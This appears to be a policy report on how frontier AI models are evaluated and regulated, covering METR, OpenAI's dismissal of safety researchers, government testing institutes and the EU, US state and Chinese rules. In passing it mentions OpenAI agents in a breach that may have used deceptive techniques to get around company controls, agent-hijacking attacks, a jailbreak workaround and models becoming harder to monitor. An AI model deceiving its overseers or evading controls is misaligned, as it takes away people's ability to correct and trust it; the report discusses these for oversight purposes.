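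The weakest surviving evidence came from informal polls on the company's chat system, in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals speeds up the whole company by less. The index is better evidence, but it measures tasks that are easy to grade and may exaggerate progress on messier ones. An earlier Anthropic system card had put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that nobody outside the company could examine.

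The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in pace. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold, whereas the company based its announcement on future models. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement from the published version.

Some redactions do less harm. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that publishing the material would have hurt the company and added little to the public's understanding of the risk. Readers could accept that judgment fairly easily because METR had described each redaction and the reason for it. In November, METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

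Anthropic's reason for the November redactions, that the details would help competitors speed up, is plausible. It is a weaker reason for withholding the full report from officials who can keep secrets, and thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it. The assessment began under an older arrangement, separate from the October agreement. Under the October terms, Anthropic should have to leave in more of the evidence, unless the narrow categories of permitted redactions turn out to cover the most important facts about training.

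### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a note published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the researchers had described, but they gave no details. They also wrote that the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal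 report that OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

The three dismissed researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI had objected to the manner of this communication without saying what was wrong or putting anything in writing. Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni was accused of talking too much to outside safety groups and denies leaking intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports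 that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

Neither side has published evidence that settles the dispute. Both could be right about some of the facts, since an employee can share information that a company considers confidential while believing that the job requires it. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to reduce its work with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR five weeks later, though its scope was smaller than METR had wanted.

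Whatever led to the dismissals, OpenAI's remaining staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. A company could reduce this caution by stating in writing what employees may share and having someone outside their chain of command decide unclear cases. Without such rules, evaluators may learn little even from many interviews.

### Government institutes

Governments can test things that private evaluators cannot. Much of what is known about nuclear weapons design and hostile states' hacking methods is classified, so someone without a security clearance cannot write the right questions or judge the answers. A drawback of classified testing is that the public may never see the results.

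The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI. It has voluntary agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, on a budget of about $10 million a year. It reports to the White House and has stopped publishing its evaluations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether CAISSI found nothing in a model or found something alarming, or whether political considerations influenced the result.

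The center has shown technical skill. Its staff found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that they first thought attackers could not use. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents and got a working attack, according to OpenAI. This took knowledge of both ordinary computer security and AI, and a tester who knew only one might have dismissed the flaws as harmless.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes much more. It has reported results that developers would not have chosen to advertise, in studies of cheating, of models' effects on real organizations during cyber tests, and of models that are becoming harder to monitor. But it cannot require developers to give it access to a model, and it is part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

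In September 2026, the United States asked that the British institute receive new models only after American testing. Claude Mythos 5.1 launched that month without a prior British test. A fixed order could leave the second tester with very little time. If a developer sets aside four weeks for government tests and the Americans take three, the British have only the last week, when the developer has the least time to change anything.

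Testing in parallel would avoid this. The 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent suggests it is worthwhile, because the British and American teams each found serious problems in an area the other was not examining. The two governments could agree to give both institutes the model on the same day while still keeping classified material with American staff.

### Who pays, and what they might want in return

A developer that pays its evaluator can hire a different one after an unfavorable report, so the evaluator may soften its criticism without being asked. Fixed fees paid in advance help a little because the evaluator can't lose its fee for the current job, but it may still want to be hired again.

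METR is funded mainly by donations. Its website says that it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget. It also has a contract with the European AI Office and receives funding from the UK AI Security Institute, so METR and the institute are not entirely separate checks on the same company.

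METR accepts large amounts of free access to companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it, and this arrangement strains the operational requirement. A developer could make METR's work harder by withdrawing the free access. METR could still evaluate some released models, but not unreleased ones, without the developer's involvement. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR did this way.

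Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. It will use its software to help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behavior, and ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the work. This may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would find it awkward to report that a training run had gone wrong if its tools had helped to steer it. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict as both auditor and consultant to Enron, and Congress later barred accountants from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. A comparable rule for AI would bar Goodfire from both improving and auditing OpenAI's models.

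Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when their organizations do not. Few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or might want to. Evaluation organizations can require staff to disclose their shares and job offers, and to wait before joining a company they have assessed. Strict rules would shrink the pool of experts further, so a waiting period of several years might do more harm than good.

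### Accreditation, legal protection and supervision

Anyone can offer to evaluate a frontier model, whereas an accountant needs a license to sign a public company's audit. A developer may not be able to tell a skilled evaluator from a lenient one, or may prefer the lenient one. An accrediting body could test evaluators by giving them a model with a hidden flaw and seeing who finds it. It could also refuse accreditation to anyone with a financial stake in the developer.

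Testers' security would also need to be checked. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only researchers who work directly with an unreleased model know about it, usually by a codename (METR 2026). Even so, attackers stole a key to some of METR's accounts for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A small nonprofit like METR cannot match the security budgets of the developers whose confidential information it holds.

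Testers without an agreement face legal risks. American law punishes unauthorized access to computers, and developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak may therefore lose an account or receive a lawyer's letter. A safe harbor would protect people who follow published rules, such as reporting a flaw privately first and not copying customers' data. The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral over whether the startup followed the rules of a bug bounty shows why those rules have to be precise. Evaluators inside a company need a contract that the company cannot cancel because of an unwelcome finding.

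Amodei wants public supervision of private auditors, as do Brundage and colleagues. The closest American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. It inspects accounting firms' work and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Its money comes from mandatory fees on companies and brokers, so no single company can punish it by refusing to pay.

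An AI version could go further and choose the auditor as well as collect the fee. Developers could then no longer pick a lenient auditor, and auditors would not lose work by being strict. If ten developers each paid $1 million for a moderate audit, the fees would equal CAISSI's yearly budget. But the supervisors would need to understand frontier models well enough to spot a poor audit, and they would be competing with auditors and developers to hire from the same few hundred people.

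## What European and US state laws require

Most of the legal duties fall on AI developers. The EU AI Act requires them to test their largest models. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Only Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor, and no law yet sets up a public body to supervise AI auditors.

| Question | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
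|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer test? | Every model with systemic risk, including by attack exercises | Whatever its own framework promises | As in California | As in California |
| When? | The Act sets no dates; the voluntary Code of Practice expects a full assessment before release and updates afterward | When the framework provides; a summary is due by release | As in California | As in California |
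| Who does it? | The developer, joined by outside evaluators under the Code; the Commission may also test | The developer; its framework must explain how it uses outsiders | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance |
| What does the public see? | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed | The framework and a report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
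| What goes to an authority? | Notice of the model, serious incidents and documents on request; under the Code, a full model report | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 15 days | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| Does a bad result forbid release? | Not automatically, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Only if the framework does | Only if the framework does | Only if the framework does |
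| What is the highest penalty? | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York |

### The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk

According to the European Commission, a developer whose model has systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the compute threshold, which can be well before training ends. Developers of other general-purpose models mainly have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

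Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the evaluation must follow standardized methods that reflect the state of the art. It must include adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming, and the developer must document it. The Act doesn't specify particular tests, set a passing score, or require anyone outside the company to take part.

The Act covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The three American states cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious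 crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A model that manipulated voters on a large scale could therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe but not as a catastrophic risk in California.

### The steps of the Code of Practice

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can sign the Code and follow it to show that it complies with the Act, or it can show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter contains the rules on testing, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. (More than 180 organizations have signed a separate code on labeling AI-generated content, which has nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.)

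The developer first writes a safety framework, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. In it, the developer defines risk tiers in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which tiers it would accept.

The developer then identifies the model's risks. The developer must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, for example by considering threats to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios describing how the harm could occur, similar to the threat models OpenAI uses for its biology tests.

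To analyze a risk, the developer gathers general evidence, such as research and reports of past incidents, and runs evaluations on the model. Its testers must draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could. This elicitation is part of the Code, although the Act does not mention it. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

Next the company compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories promise that if the risk is too high, they will not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until they have reduced it. This is the closest that European rules come to an automatic ban. However, the company itself defines the tiers and judges which one the model falls into, and its decisions stand at least until the AI Office disagrees.

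As the last step before release, the developer sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what could change that conclusion. The report describes the developer's evaluations and includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. Officials can use these to check, for example, whether a model scored low because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer. The report is due by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith may send a shorter version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before officials see the full report.

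The developer must update the report after learning something that undermines it, and at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It has to publish summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the European public may learn less about a model than the AI Office does.

### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Signatories also promise to have independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience in evaluating models, and good information security. Signatories must give them enough access, time and information, and may not store or analyze the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without permission.

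The Code has two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process, or than certain older models already on the market. To use it, the developer must know the earlier model well and have no reason to think its risks were unacceptable. The new model must have no materially different risk scenarios and score at most negligibly higher on simple capability benchmarks. The developer must also know of no other difference that could make the new model more dangerous.

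This exception saves a lot of work when a company releases a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to behavior, as the UK AI Security Institute's study of cheating suggests. A new model could therefore match its predecessor's scores but behave worse, and a developer that skipped the tests might not know.

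The second exception applies when the developer has looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A developer that finds nobody may go ahead, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world do this work full-time, so some developers will search in good faith and find nobody. A search could also fail because the company offered too little time or demanded a veto over publication, so the AI Office would need to check the terms offered as well as the result.

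### What the AI Office can enforce and has done

The duties for new models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Help Net Security reports that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. Those rules cover uses such as hiring and medical devices. The delay did not change when enforcement began for general-purpose models.

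The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

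According to Mondaq, some developers of the world's most advanced models received requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the AI Office asked companies how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Office also asked what access they gave external evaluators and how they followed up on the evaluators' recommendations. The answers should show whether "adequate" access under the Code means access through a company laptop or through an ordinary chatbot account.

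Mätzler warns that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Under the Act, a model developer that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

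The Commission became blunter in September, after more details emerged about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers that it was "high time" to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

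A recall would need strong evidence, and the Commission does not want to depend on developers to provide it. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. It can demand access to a model through the API that customers use or more deeply, including through its source code. Under a Commission regulation on EUR-Lex, the Commission specifies the technical means and conditions of that access in each case. The regulation also sets rules for appointing independent experts to test on the Commission's behalf.

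The AI Office can also inspect a company's premises and interview people there, but Mondaq describes these powers only for AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The rules for models rely on documents and evaluations. These limits could matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach, which mostly involved an unreleased research model, especially since it is unsettled whether the Act covers a company's internal use of a model.

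The AI Office's only known actions against model developers so far are requests for information. It has announced no fines or recalls. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. This is a reasonable start four months into enforcement, but the hardest question is still whether the Commission would withdraw a popular model from the European market because of a disputed test.

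### California's first attempt

California came close to requiring tests in late August 2024, when both houses of the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill would have forbidden release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable, and it would have required yearly outside audits from 2026.

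Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He then asked a group of experts for a better approach, and they reported in June 2025.

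SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, follows their report. The California State Assembly's analysis describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, since both cover only models above 10^26 FLOP. The main change is that SB 53 requires less of the companies it covers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a way to protect the public while encouraging innovation.

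### SB 53: a published plan and two kinds of report

California's SB 53, available in full in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mainly requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognize dangerous abilities, how it reduces risk, its use of outside testers, its protection of unreleased model weights and its management of risk from internal use. The company must also explain how it reviews test results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.

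The law does not prescribe any of these answers. A company's framework could commit it to stopping a release if its model scores above a certain level, or only to having senior staff discuss the score. But once the company has published a commitment, breaking it is a violation for which the attorney general can seek up to $1 million.

A company must review its framework every year and may change it at any time. It must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. On one reading, a company could weaken its framework, release a model under the new version the same week and publish the change a month later.

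The second duty is to issue a report with each new or substantially modified model by the time it is released. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. An ordinary system card can satisfy this duty. No official has to read the report before the model is released, and a company that involved no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

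Developers need no such report for a model that stays inside the company, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the law gives the office no express right to demand the full assessment.

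Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. If METR was right that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company was progressing, the outcome of a case under this rule could depend on whether Anthropic's wording was reasonable. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the originals for five years.

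SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of serious danger made to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues inside the company. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR, so it would do little to protect a researcher dismissed for telling METR more than the company allowed.

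### How New York's law changed

In June 2025, the New York legislature passed a much stricter bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced nearly the whole text with one modeled on California's law.

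| Subject | Bill as passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Internal use | Counted as deployment, so the ban covered it | Does not count as deployment; the developer sends the state summaries of the risk |
| Records of tests | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results |
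| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Included theft of weights or unprompted behavior, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Mainly incidents that cause death, injury or enormous damage |
| Court orders | The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation | Not provided for |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The biggest loss is the ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk". Under the original bill, the attorney general could have argued in court that a model was too dangerous to release, even if the developer had fully followed its own plan. Hochul's complaint has some force, because the bill did not define "unreasonable risk". A company would have had to guess what a court might decide, perhaps after a disaster had made the risk look obvious. But negligence law regularly depends on what is reasonable,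 and courts work out the meaning case by case.

The definition of a reportable incident also changed. The Hugging Face breach apparently killed and injured nobody. Under the amended definition, which California shares, it would probably be reportable only if the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls, and if this had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute both points. The breach fits more easily into the original bill's category of a model acting on its own, without a user's request, though the state would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm.

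Senate Bill 8828 amended New York's law and made it stronger in some respects. It requires a report with each new model, and summaries of internal risk on a schedule the state must agree to. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by charges on large developers. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements, which the attorney general alone could not have done under the original bill. It will publish a yearly report from 2028 and can recommend changes to the law. If the office hires people who understand frontier models, it could make New York's law more demanding than California's without new legislation.

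Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, covering ownership and contact details, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This is the only condition in the amended law that directly blocks a model. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, regardless of its test results.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, imposes most of the same duties and adds an audit. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit are not required until January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to look for auditors before then. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

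The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to one section of the act, which covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading statements. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, but the duty to report incidents and the protections for employees are in other sections. An auditor could therefore give a company a good report even if it had failed to report a serious incident, unless the failure also broke the company's own framework.

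The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor then signs to certify the results, but this does not certify that any model is safe. For example, the auditor can confirm that a developer ran all three tests it promised, even if the tests were poor.

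Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result. Auditors do not need a license, and the act does not require developers to change auditors after some years. The act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could audit a developer while selling it other services, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron, or whether free access to models would count as a financial interest.

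The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The act refers to "materials" and does not mention access to the models themselves. An auditor who could read about the tests but not repeat them would provide roughly the lowest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose.

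Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The act does exempt unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" those authorities from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state might obtain some. The New York State Senate's early print of that state's bill also required a yearly audit, in wording much like Illinois's, but allowed officials to see everything except what federal law required the company to withhold.

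The audit will usually come too late to affect a particular release. If a company releases a model in February 2028 and receives its audit report in November, the public may not read about a skipped test until December, ten months after the release. Expecting the report could still make the company more careful in February, and the findings could improve its next release.

Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois also differs from the other states in letting developers comply by following an equivalent federal regime only if that regime also requires independent audits. A federal law that required only transparency would therefore not replace the Illinois audit unless Congress expressly overrode state law. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar independent verification system.

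### A required test or a company's own plan

The three state laws let each developer write its own plan and punish only developers that break theirs. The AI Act, by contrast, requires testing but lets developers choose the tests, with the Code as a guide and the AI Office able to object. Neither the states nor the EU requires every developer to run the same test with the same passing score.

A fixed test would stop companies from writing easier ones for themselves. Officials could compare developers directly, and a careful company would not lose customers to a careless one that had promised less. A failure would also be hard to explain away. Current laws allow two companies to test for the same danger in such different ways that nobody can tell which model is riskier, as the cyber scores of Anthropic and OpenAI show.

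A test named in a statute would go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra has already saturated ExploitBench, so a law that required it would now be of little use. Legislators would also have to settle technical details that change the result. For example, Astra's score on one of OpenAI's biological weapons tests fell above or below the warning level depending on how the company counted refusals. If a law named that test without a rule for refusals, the developer could choose whichever count gave a passing score. Developers could also train their models on a test they knew was coming.

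A published plan avoids these problems because the company can change its tests as its models change, and because it draws on the developer's knowledge of its own systems, which no legislature can match. The California legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently. But a company could ignore its own framework without breaking any rule written for AI. SB 53 made these promises enforceable, which adds little burden for a company that already meant to keep them.

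If a law punishes only broken promises, a company can protect itself by promising less. Suppose one developer promises thorough tests every three months and misses one, while a competitor promises to test "as appropriate" and does very little. The first developer has broken the law, but the second may not have. An audit strengthens this incentive because a detailed plan gives the auditor more deviations to find. But a published audit report could also embarrass the company with the empty plan, if the auditor is willing to describe how little there was to check.

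Small penalties weaken both state approaches. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.005% of the yearly revenue of a $20 billion company, and a week's delay to a release could easily cost more. Under the AI Act, a company with €20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to €600 million. The states therefore depend more on companies' concern for their reputations, and on the chance that a broken promise would count against a company if someone harmed by its model sued under ordinary law.

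The original New York bill and SB 1047 offered a third approach, in which the law prohibits unreasonable risk and lets the company choose how to avoid it. This would have removed the incentive to write a weak plan, but neither a developer nor an official could have been sure in advance how much testing was enough. The EU reduces that uncertainty by letting a developer rely on the Code, while keeping the power to act against a model that still looks dangerous. The EU's arrangement seems the best of the existing ones on paper, but it depends on whether the AI Office has the skill to judge a model and is willing to act.

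A simpler improvement would be to require plans that an outsider can check. An early version of New York's bill required enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed its plan. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed, and Illinois did not adopt it. From 2028, auditors under Illinois law may therefore have to certify compliance with plans that are too vague for a company to violate.

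## Government review before release

In Europe and the three American states, a developer can release a model without government approval. A government that wants to hold models back can make approval a legal condition of launch, as China does for public chatbots. It can also ask a developer to wait, and the developer is more likely to agree if the government has a harsher power it could use instead. The US government used both a request and an order in June 2026.

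### China's assessment and registration

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require a safety assessment and registration for any service that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this covers almost every chatbot open to the Chinese public. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to register it.

The company first tests its training data and model against a national standard, either itself or through an outside laboratory. It sends the results, test questions, list of blocked keywords, data-labeling rules and user agreement to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Provincial officials check these documents and question the model themselves. They then pass the case to the national office, which can test the model again before it decides. An approved service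 receives a registration number that the company must display.

A company that builds an app on an already registered model goes through a simpler local procedure. By the end of March 2025, the national office had registered 346 services. The Measures set no deadline for officials to decide, so a company cannot be sure when it can launch. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules, or block it if it is foreign.

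The tests follow the standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 and was developed from a 2024 technical document. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies follow it because regulators judge applications by it.

| What the company tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on all 31 listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
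| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

Eight of the 31 risks concern political and other banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, violence and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement and leaks of trade secrets, and seven concern people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers, which matter most in services such as medical advice.

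The third test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. It has 300 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 15.

A model can meet the pass rates and still have serious gaps. The question bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, or 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. A model that answered all 50 questions on separatism badly could still score about 97%. Officials would probably catch such a model in their own tests, so the pass rates are better understood as a minimum for applying.

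The standard's bigger limitation is that none of its 31 risks is about skill at cyberattack, help with biological weapons or escape from human control. Although China requires approval, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra could therefore pass the standard's tests if its answers were politically acceptable. Because the rules apply to services, they also do little to stop a company from publishing a model's weights for download abroad.

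### Executive Order 14409

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, until President Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025.

Trump signed his own order on the subject on June 2, 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The draft had asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued that this would delay products, and the final version cut the period to 30 days.

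*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process for measuring how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, uses this process to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners.

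The review starts 30 days before the partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as starting 30 days before public release. If the partners then had the model to themselves for three weeks, the public would get it about seven weeks after the review started.

A developer can calculate its training compute, but it cannot look up a classified threshold, so it has to ask the government whether a model is covered. The designation also depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

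The order sets no passing score and gives officials no power to stop a release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That limit applies only to the section, and a later clause preserves any powers that other laws give federal agencies. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

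### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone on June 12.

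The two sides disagree about the danger. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround in Fable 5 that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It added that the order gave no details of the government's concern.

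The public evidence favors Anthropic. Several models, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working demonstration in Amazon's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed. The government may have had other evidence, but it has not published any that would settle the matter.

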